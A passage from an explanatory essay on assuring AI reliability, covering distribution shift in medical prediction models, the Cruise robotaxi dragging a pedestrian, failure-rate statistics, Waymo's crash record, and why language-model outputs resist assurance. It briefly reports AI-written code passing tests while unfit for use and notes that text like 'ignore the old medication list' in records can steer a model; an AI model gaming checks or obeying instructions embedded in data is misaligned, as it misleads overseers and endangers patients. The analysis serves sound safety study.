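Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. In the fog example, only the mix of conditions changed. A new scanner can change how the same disease looks, and a difference in hospital routine can change what a record means. If one hospital orders a certain blood test for everyone and another orders it only for patients the doctors are worried about, having had the test is a sign of possible illness only at the second hospital.

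The best-known medical case is a model that warns hospital staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against 38,455 hospital stays. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while sending alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on the developer's fact sheet.

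Part of that difference arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers measured success differently. Epic defined sepsis by the treatment patients received, whereas the researchers used diagnostic criteria and discarded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the model could look accurate by relying on the doctor's judgment. At other hospitals, its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

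Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's own figures, and it outperformed the first version at all four sites. Every site had adjusted the model before using it, so the study cannot show how well it would have performed without adjustment.

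The sites still differed considerably. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to send an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. Even with its own threshold, only 13% of the patients Michigan flagged had sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better on infections patients already have when they arrive than on those they develop in hospital, which are more common at large specialist centres such as Michigan's.

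*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict when intensive-care patients would get worse. Only 84 had tested the model at a new hospital. In those tests, the AUC fell by 0.037 on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the tests and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, and the worst drop was 0.391. Moving a model to a new hospital therefore typically causes a moderate loss. The danger is the few very large losses, which a hospital cannot predict from the developer's results. Because an AUC is an average over patients, a moderate fall may also hide a steep one in some group.

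Results for medical images tend to be worse. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, every model did worse on outside data, and AUC fell by an average of 0.12. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six models, all of which lost some accuracy on outside data. One model, trained to find fractures in younger patients, raised many more false alarms in older patients.

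### Confidence that stays high when accuracy falls

A loss of accuracy would be less dangerous if the model's confidence fell with it. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 90% of the patients it gives a 90% chance of disease should have it. A good AUC does not guarantee good calibration, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Doubling every patient's predicted risk, such as from 5% to 10% or from 20% to 40%, would not change the ranking or the AUC.

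Many classifiers convert their internal scores into percentages that must total 100 across a fixed list of labels. A network whose only labels are "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" must divide 100% between them, even for a picture unlike anything in its training data. Training links the percentages to accuracy on familiar pictures, but does not ensure that the link holds for unfamiliar ones. In fog, a detector may therefore report 99% confidence that the road is clear, and a car designed to slow down when confidence drops below 90% will not do so. Engineers can add a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs, but this helps only if that detector recognises the fog as unfamiliar.

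D'Amour and colleagues compared two of their eye-disease models that differed only in their random seed. The two were calibrated almost identically on four familiar types of camera but differed markedly on a fifth, unfamiliar type. A developer who had checked calibration only on the first four would therefore have learned little about the fifth.

Pedersen and colleagues found overconfidence even without a move to a new hospital. They attached small classifiers to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, and trained the classifiers on two public collections of X-rays. The AUCs were between 0.839 and 0.905, but all the classifiers gave probabilities that were too high. The worst results came from a collection in which only 0.4% of patients had the disease, and the estimates are uncertain with so few cases. The data had other faults, including a skull X-ray labelled with lung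 diseases.

### The Cruise accident

People can often improvise in an unfamiliar situation because they know a great deal about the world beyond the task at hand. A driverless car has much less of this knowledge to draw on. On 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

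The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when their traffic light turned green. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against her own signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car had predicted that she would leave its lane in time, and while she was still in it, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour. The next few seconds, counted from the moment the Cruise car hit her, went as follows:

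| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision, but its software does not consider one |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −2.0 s | The Cruise car stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 s | She enters its lane 21.5 feet ahead, and immediate braking would avoid contact, but the car speeds up slightly |
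| −0.25 s | The car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her trapped underneath |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over made sense for the side impact that the software had registered. The car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", as Waymo says its own cars do. A human driver would have reasoned that somebody who was just in front of the car, and had disappeared with a bump, was probably under it. The Cruise car had evidence of this, because one of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the system briefly detected the legs without classifying them. The car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, and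 it stopped earlier only because her body made a wheel spin, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement.

The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, so this is the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for staff at a remote centre to confirm that it was safe to move. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.

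Cruise employees called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". The company's chief executive described the accident as an extremely rare edge case and set it against Cruise's overall safety record, but an overall record doesn't show how a system performs in rare conditions. Koopman replies that robotaxis will keep encountering dangerous situations that other people cause, and must respond reasonably to the great majority of them. A great many such accidents are possible, even though each one is unlikely.

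Cruise did not volunteer information about the dragging when it first met regulators. California suspended its permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 cars. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman warns that the investigation report is partly redacted and probably presents Cruise as favorably as possible, so the car's actual performance may have been worse.

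### Does more training data cure brittleness?

If a detector fails in fog because it was trained on too little fog, the obvious remedy is to train it on more. Larger and more varied training sets help. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image experiment with a larger network that had first been trained on about 300 million pictures. Accuracy on heavily pixelated photographs rose from 19.7% to 55.5%. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, it rose from 25.9% to 52.0%. Because the network and the training data were both larger, the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Vision models have also improved a lot since 2020, which strengthens the case for larger networks and training sets.

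Recent medical studies suggest the same, though they changed the model rather than the amount of data. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network on breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and agreement hardly changed. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* reports AUCs above 0.95 for deep networks at one outside site and below 0.7 for the simpler models. At a second site, two of the deep networks scored 0.912 and 0.818.

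The chest-drain shortcut also looks weaker in MedCLIP. Pedersen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than in the older model. Broader training may have helped, but the comparison is rough because another program had supplied the drain labels for the healthy lungs. When the researchers checked five of those images, they found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

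More varied data can even create a shortcut. Zech and colleagues' network had data from two hospital systems, and the difference between them made the hospital a useful clue. Adding a third would help only if it weakened the link between the hospital and the disease. Developers of much larger models still face this problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes how Kömen and colleagues used 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres to test 20 models for examining tissue samples. Several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. When the researchers deliberately tied centres to diagnoses, models with more access to such technical cues made more errors.

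Scaling up also leaves some arbitrariness in which rule a model learns. In tests by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of the larger models disagreed on 9% of ordinary photographs and on 25% of ObjectNet's pictures of the same kinds of object. Geirhos and colleagues argue that data alone rarely determine the rule, however much data there is.

More data therefore helps a lot with conditions that developers can name and record, such as fog, old scanners or a new hospital. It helps much less with events like the Cruise accident, because each is so rare that the next one will probably look different.

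### How people fail

People take shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues compare neural networks to students who memorise a chapter for a multiple-choice exam and cannot answer a question that requires understanding. People also recognise objects faster in the places they expect to find them. But an unexpected background affects their judgement much less than a network's, and many of the changes that cause vision models to fail, such as moderate blur or an odd viewing angle, give people little trouble.

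The comparison is less favorable to humans on the road. In the Cruise accident, the Nissan's driver hit a pedestrian who was standing in plain view, braked only afterwards and fled. Human drivers also get tired, drunk and distracted, even in familiar conditions.

A fair comparison must use one standard. Koopman criticises the investigators for switching between several, sometimes judging the Cruise car as a highly capable robot, sometimes as an immature one, and sometimes against a human who could not have reacted so quickly. The investigators also conceded that an alert and attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. That standard is demanding, since many drivers are neither alert nor attentive, but almost any driver would have known that they had just hit someone.

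Human errors are also more varied than those of AI systems. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. Carchidi reports that so many needed help at once that Waymo's remote staff appear to have been overwhelmed. Human drivers handle dark traffic lights with varying skill, but all the drivers in a city are unlikely to stop for the same reason. Thick fog can still cause many drivers to crash at once, so the difference is one of degree.

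Whether a brittle system is safer than a person can depend on where it works. If a human driver misses 1% of pedestrians in normal conditions and 5% in fog, that driver would miss about 1% overall in the dry city, more than five times the detector's rate. On the foggy coast, the driver would miss 1.4% and the detector 4.1%. Their miss rates would be equal where about 2.5% of encounters happen in fog.

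## How much evidence a failure-rate claim needs

Comparing a detector with a human driver requires knowing how often each fails. A 5% miss rate shows up within a few dozen trials, but a developer who claims one failure in a million may test for months without seeing any, and then has to work out how much that proves.

### What a clean test run shows

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

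(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 braking tests without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than about 0.3%. To claim that it is no higher than one in a million, the engineer needs 3 million tests without a failure.

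The 95% means that a system with a failure probability above 3/*n* would fail at least once in at least 95% of such runs. It is not the probability that this particular system is good. To estimate that, an assessor needs a starting belief, called a prior, and updates it with Bayes' rule. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies both approaches to driverless cars, warns that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on either.

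The simplest prior treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* successes, Bayes' rule turns it into the density (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of *n* more successes is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over that density:

∫₀¹ (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)²ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1)

This probability is two-thirds after one success, 52% after ten, and almost exactly 50% after a thousand. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has about an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For *m* more trials, the formula becomes (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the same system has only about a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 10,000 hours.

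For the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours, each hour can count as a trial. A system must run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds of running for another billion without failure. Bloomfield and Rushby put that at around 115,000 years of testing. The 3/*n* rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies day and night would reduce these times to about 115 and 340 years. A single failure during testing raises the 3 in the rule to about 4.7. In practice, engineers would repair the fault, and testing would have to start again on the repaired system.

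### What the statistics assume

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the rule requires only 3,000 trials. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even this is demanding, because the trials count only under certain conditions. The tests must be random draws from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. The test oracle, which decides whether an output is right, must be correct. The system must not change, and the future must resemble the past. AI makes all of these conditions harder to meet.

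Testers cannot list everything that might appear in front of a car's cameras, so they cannot draw a random sample from such a list. Driving in real traffic avoids this problem, but only for the places and seasons in which the cars drive, and it supplies little evidence about rare conditions. If one mile in 1,000 runs past roadworks, 250 million miles without a failure include 250,000 miles beside roadworks. This supports an upper bound of 12 failures per billion miles overall, but the bound beside roadworks is 1,000 times higher, at 12 per million miles. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore proposes estimating the failure probability separately for each kind of situation.

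A crash is easy to recognise as a failure, but when a car overlooks a pedestrian who happens to step back, the failure may go unnoticed unless somebody studies the recording. If the oracle (the method for judging whether a trial failed) detects only half of all failures, *n* apparently clean trials support an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. For open-ended text, there may be no reliable oracle.

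The trials also have to be independent. A thousand cars running the same software in one city on one day provide fewer than a thousand independent tests, because one unusual condition can make many of them fail at once. For example, seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on the same day in May 2026.

Software updates are the most serious difficulty. Strictly speaking, each update produces a different system and resets the count of clean trials to zero, so a developer that updates every few weeks never builds up a long record for any one version. Moving to a new location causes a similar problem because the operational profile changes even though the software stays the same, as when the pedestrian detector moved from a dry city to a foggy coast.

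Operating conditions can also change when the company changes nothing. Cities rebuild junctions, hospitals adopt new scanners, and pedestrians may step into the road more readily once they learn that robotaxis stop for them. Bloomfield and Rushby add that software can accumulate stored data over time or become exposed to new attacks, so a long failure-free record may reflect a period when the system held less data and was exposed to fewer attacks.

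### Prior confidence in the design

The even-chance result holds for an assessor who knows only a system's test record. Engineers who have examined a conventional design know much more. If they are confident that it contains no faults, they can conclude more from a clean test run than that assessor can.

Conservative Bayesian inference makes this precise without requiring assessors to state beliefs they do not have. They state how confident they are that the system has no faults, and the method then finds the most conservative prior among the infinitely many that fit their stated beliefs (*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, 2018).

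Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the system has no faults and so never fails. If it does have faults, let *q* be its failure probability. After *n* clean trials, the chance of *m* more is:

[*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The assessor does not know *q* and uses whichever value makes this chance smallest. The results for a long test run are as follows:

| Prior belief | Chance of *n* more clean trials | Chance of 10*n* more |
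|---|---|---|
| Every failure probability equally likely | 50% | 9% |
| 10% confident of no faults | at least 48% | at least 16% |
| 50% confident of no faults | at least 83% | at least 60% |
| 95% confident of no faults | at least 99% | at least 96% |

The first row uses one particular prior and the others use the worst case, which is why a little confidence can produce a lower figure than none. Testing helps because a system with a high *q* would probably have failed already, and one with a very low *q* will probably not fail soon, so the danger comes from values in between. The last row matches Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb that, with 95% prior confidence, *n* failure-free hours make another 10*n* likely. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the theory of such worst-case predictions.

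The strong result in that last row comes mostly from the prior. Someone who is 95% sure that a system has no faults is already at least 95% sure, before any test, that it will never fail. The result is therefore only as good as the grounds for that 95%, which in conventional software come from inspecting the design.

Nobody can do that for a learned pedestrian detector, and its developers already know that it misses some people. They can hold only a weaker belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Such a belief cannot support a much stricter claim. If the true rate were just under one in 1,000, the detector would have about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure and almost no chance of completing 10,000.

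### Using early operation to support later operation

Even with 95% prior confidence, a billion hours of assured operation would require 100 million hours of testing. Bootstrapping avoids this by making the claim in stages. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, only a few copies of a new system are in use in the first year, and they run for perhaps 100,000 hours in total. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support that year, and ten copies running continuously could complete them in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support a million more, and five such tenfold steps lead from the original 10,000 hours to a billion.

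*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how Bishop and colleagues turned this into a staged policy for driverless cars. The size of each stage depends on a conservative prediction of failure-free operation over a limited future period, so exposure stays small while evidence is scarce.

Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. By the even-chance formula, a developer with 10,000 failure-free hours and no other information has about a 1 in 11 chance of getting through the next 100,000 hours without a failure, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching a billion hours without one. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with Koopman, and report that he considers bootstrapping sound when it starts from justified confidence in the design.

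He also points out that early users face a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but reply that exposing early users to this risk is ethical as long as it is tolerable from the start and experience then reduces the estimate further. Their reply is reasonable for a system with strong initial assurance, but less convincing for a robotaxi, because the initial assurance is weaker and pedestrians share the risk without having agreed to it.

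A failure in service interrupts the chain but need not end it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. This depends on operators reporting and investigating every incident, as airlines do. It also depends on repairs working reasonably often, but Waymo's updates for closed freeway lanes repeatedly failed to fully fix the problem.

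Bootstrapping also suits AI badly because robotaxi companies grow largely by moving into new cities, so each increase in exposure changes the operational profile and usually brings new software. Researchers are looking for ways to carry some evidence across these changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cites work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that lets safe operation before an update count as evidence after it, assuming the update is an improvement.

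*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) does something similar for a change of setting. In its numerical example, the assessor starts out 80% confident in the system and 90% confident that the new setting is no harder than the old one, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving in the new setting and 14% in the old. With 200 clean scenarios in the new setting and none in the old, confidence in the system reaches 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, after which more old evidence hardly helps. Clean scenarios in the new setting raise confidence more. The example assumes a move to easier conditions, which a company expanding from Phoenix to a snowy city could not assume.

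### How many miles without a death?

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year over some 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or roughly 12 deaths per billion miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a robotaxi fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ (12 per billion), or 250 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Human drivers would average three deaths over the same distance and have a 5% chance of causing none. Showing a rate ten times lower would take 2.5 billion miles without a death, and showing one a hundred times lower would take 25 billion.

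Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. That exceeds the 250 million miles required if there are no deaths, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it counts them together with serious injuries.

People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, whoever was to blame. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. A fair comparison with human drivers has to include such cases, because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault.

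The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet added around 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, one unchanged version would need about 15 months to cover 250 million miles. Waymo released new freeway software in June and again in November.

### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are far more common, so they give a much clearer picture. Waymo publishes these rates for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026:

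| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, and builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human drivers' crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is.

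Drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be roughly 74% lower.

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals, using a Poisson method for the rates and a binomial one for the percentage differences. Their width depends mainly on the number of Waymo crashes. The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,024. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the interval for the reduction runs from about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries and deaths, the figures imply about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, and the interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%. These intervals account only for chance and would not show whether the benchmark was wrong for some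 other reason.

There is less evidence in a new city. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so having none there is strong evidence of a lower crash rate. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have none roughly 15% of the time.

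The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has checked part of this record independently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the official description of each robotaxi crash from July 2021 to the end of 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers counted only crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The classification was subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any case without such agreement together.

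The size of the benefit varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash. IIHS also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo adjusted for driving in the city's riskier parts, which probably explains some of the gap.

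The advantage also depends on the type of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. It finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's results, but its method cannot show whether the overall crash rate is lower. Other robotaxi companies do not publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates.

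The average human driver may be a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo addressed the effect of old cars in an insurance study covering 25 million miles. Bodily injury claims for its vehicles were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent human-driven models. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

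The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. This suggests fewer deaths as well, but the evidence for that is less direct. In Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those crashes all began with human mistakes, so the simulations don't cover deaths that a driverless car might cause in ways human drivers rarely do. Cruise's car nearly killed someone in such a way when it dragged a trapped pedestrian.

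Waymo uses a safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses the crash data afterwards to check the process.

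## Why the outputs of general-purpose models are hard to assure

Waymo can calculate a crash rate for its cars because they all do the same job. A general-purpose model may draft an email for one person and summarise medical notes for another. No single kind of event counts as a failure in both tasks, so nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the model.

General-purpose models are extremely capable, but they still sometimes fail at questions most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures. It also cites an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for more than a century one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest.

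A highly capable model can often produce the right answer, but its ability doesn't establish how often an output will be wrong or whether anyone will notice. Failed attempts matter unusually little in mathematics, where a model can produce a thousand wrong proofs before a right one because a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, rejects the wrong ones. A hospital that uses a model on every patient's notes needs each output to be right, and it usually has nothing like a proof checker.

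### Three claims about an output

Suppose a hospital uses a model to write discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue. The hospital could make three claims about these summaries, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

A doctor can establish that a model's summary of a patient's record is correct by comparing it with the full record, without knowing anything about the model. This takes time, and the doctor has to repeat it for each patient because each comparison covers only one summary.

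To support the claim that at most one summary in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a hospital has to define which summaries the claim covers and what counts as a dangerous error. It then has to check a random sample from real use, and keep the model unchanged in the meantime. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no dangerous errors in 3,000 summaries would support the claim with 95% confidence, but the hospital still could not predict which future summaries will contain one.

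No number of tests can establish that a model's summaries will never recommend a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. A hospital would need either a mathematical proof of this, which nobody knows how to produce for a large language model, or a separate program that compares every drug in the summary with the allergy list and blocks any match. That program would be reliable only if it recognised every brand name, abbreviation and misspelling, and a summary that passed it could still contain other errors.

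Developers mostly publish average scores on standard tests. These scores measure how well a model answers the test questions, but a hospital that uses the model to write summaries needs to know how good those summaries are.

### What a failure rate requires

To justify a failure rate, an assessor needs a specified task, a known operational profile, a test oracle, a system that stays the same, and failures that engineers can foresee well enough to look for. None of these conditions holds for a general-purpose model that people may use for anything, so nobody can justify a failure rate for it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes a similar argument about policing.

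The developers of a narrow system have to specify its task before they can build it, because they need examples labelled with the right answer. With a general-purpose model they can skip this step, and a user can create a new application just by typing an instruction, called a prompt. A police officer might ask for a short summary of an incident report to put on file. A supervisor might later read that summary when deciding whether somebody needs protection. An omission that was harmless in the file could then leave that person in danger, although nobody chose or tested the model for that decision. Relins and Birks conclude that a rule allowing only "low-stakes" uses is hard to apply, because the stakes depend on how an output is later used.

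The operational profile is just as hard to determine. Operators in a chemical plant's control room might ask an assistant about maintenance dates and shift notes on most days. During a leak, they will ask hurried, incomplete questions that nobody has asked before, and a sample of ordinary days will contain almost none of these. Robotaxi companies have the same difficulty with rare road conditions, but their engineers can record traffic before the robotaxis arrive, whereas what operators ask depends partly on the assistant itself. Once they find that it is good at locating procedures, they may start asking it what to do.

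A test oracle needs an agreed standard of correctness. Relins and Birks argue that most open-ended outputs have no such standard. Two doctors, for example, can write different discharge summaries that are equally good, and a summary in which every sentence is true can still mislead by leaving out the patient's fall on the ward. Relins and Birks add that automatic checks, where they exist, can also mislead, and cite a 2025 study by Rein in which programs written by AI passed their tests but were frequently unfit for use. Their argument is weaker for the parts of an output that do have a right answer. A hospital can measure how often summaries give the wrong dose, but its doctors would have to agree on what makes a summary bad before it could measure how often summaries are bad.

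A model can also change without its users doing anything. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their test questions, but before they ran the final evaluation, Google retired the model and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A clinic that had tested the older model would have been using the newer one, to which its test results no longer applied. Such changes are common, but a hospital can avoid them by running its own fixed copy of a model or paying a supplier to keep one version available.

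Finally, assurance requires engineers to foresee the kinds of failure they need to test for. Police forces can check a narrow model that predicts reoffending by comparing its error rates for different ethnic groups. A model that writes reports, however, might describe one group as "aggressive" and another as "distressed" for the same behaviour. No single report has to contain an obvious mistake, because the pattern appears only across many of them. Someone who suspects this pattern can search for it, but there are many others that nobody has thought of. Standard tests may miss them. Relins and Birks cite research by Bai and colleagues in which models that passed ordinary bias tests still associated race with criminality when tested indirectly.

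A model that is hard to assure may still have a low failure rate. It could summarise incidents better than most police officers do, and the force using it would still be unable to demonstrate that.

### Does a fixed purpose solve the problem?

The hospital could answer this argument by buying a tool that only drafts discharge summaries, with fixed instructions that staff cannot change. The model would then seem to be a narrow component like any other.

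A fixed purpose does help a great deal. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, explain, it allows engineers to identify the system's hazards and work out how much assurance each one needs. The hospital can list the ways in which a summary might hurt someone, such as a wrong dose, a missing allergy or a mix-up between two patients. It can set a target for each, and test the tool on several thousand past cases. But the purpose restores some of the requirements more fully than others:

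| Requirement | Open use | Discharge summaries only |
|---|---|---|
| Specified task | Whatever the user types | Clear |
| Operational profile | Unknown, and changes as users learn | Estimated from past patients, although the notes are still free text |
| Test oracle | Varies with the task, and often missing | Good for doses and allergies, weak for omissions |
| Stable system | The supplier can change the model | The same, unless the contract fixes a version |
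| Foreseeable failures | Open-ended | Main hazards known, but many ways for each to arise |

The tool's inputs remain almost unlimited because it has to read whatever staff typed during the patient's stay, which may include pasted emails and a note about somebody else. A language model also receives its instructions and its data both as text, so if a nurse has written "ignore the old medication list" to a colleague, that sentence may affect how the model treats every list in the record.

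The tool's output can also depend on how its input is worded. If two nurses describe the same fall in different words, the tool may mention it in one summary and leave it out of the other. Testers can try several phrasings of each case, but not all of them.

Errors are also hard to spot, because a model can state a wrong dose as fluently as a right one. A doctor reading a colleague's summary can treat careless writing as some sign of careless thinking, but Relins and Birks point out that a model's prose provides no such sign.

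They therefore argue that classification should follow "the model, not the wrapper", so that a system counts as general-purpose AI if a general-purpose model performs any step in it, however narrow the finished product looks. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly hold that a system built around a large language model has the model's general weaknesses as well as the hazards of its own purpose. Developers can reduce these weaknesses with further training or more careful instructions, but they can't remove them, because the defects are hugely numerous and each is rare.

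Relins and Birks go too far in treating all such systems alike. If a tool reads a patient's description of symptoms and assigns one of four urgency levels, a clinic can compare its choices with those of experienced nurses and calculate an error rate, as it would for any classifier. The tool's input is open-ended, as a pedestrian detector's is. The distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI matters much more when the output is a page of text.

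### Why language models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They explain such errors by the way developers make language models. Developers first train a base model to imitate a very large collection of text, by assigning a probability to each possible statement. Kalai and colleagues relate this to the simpler task of telling valid statements from plausible errors. Any base model can do the simpler task after a fashion, if one labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. They then test these labels on a mixture of half valid statements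 and half random errors, and prove that:

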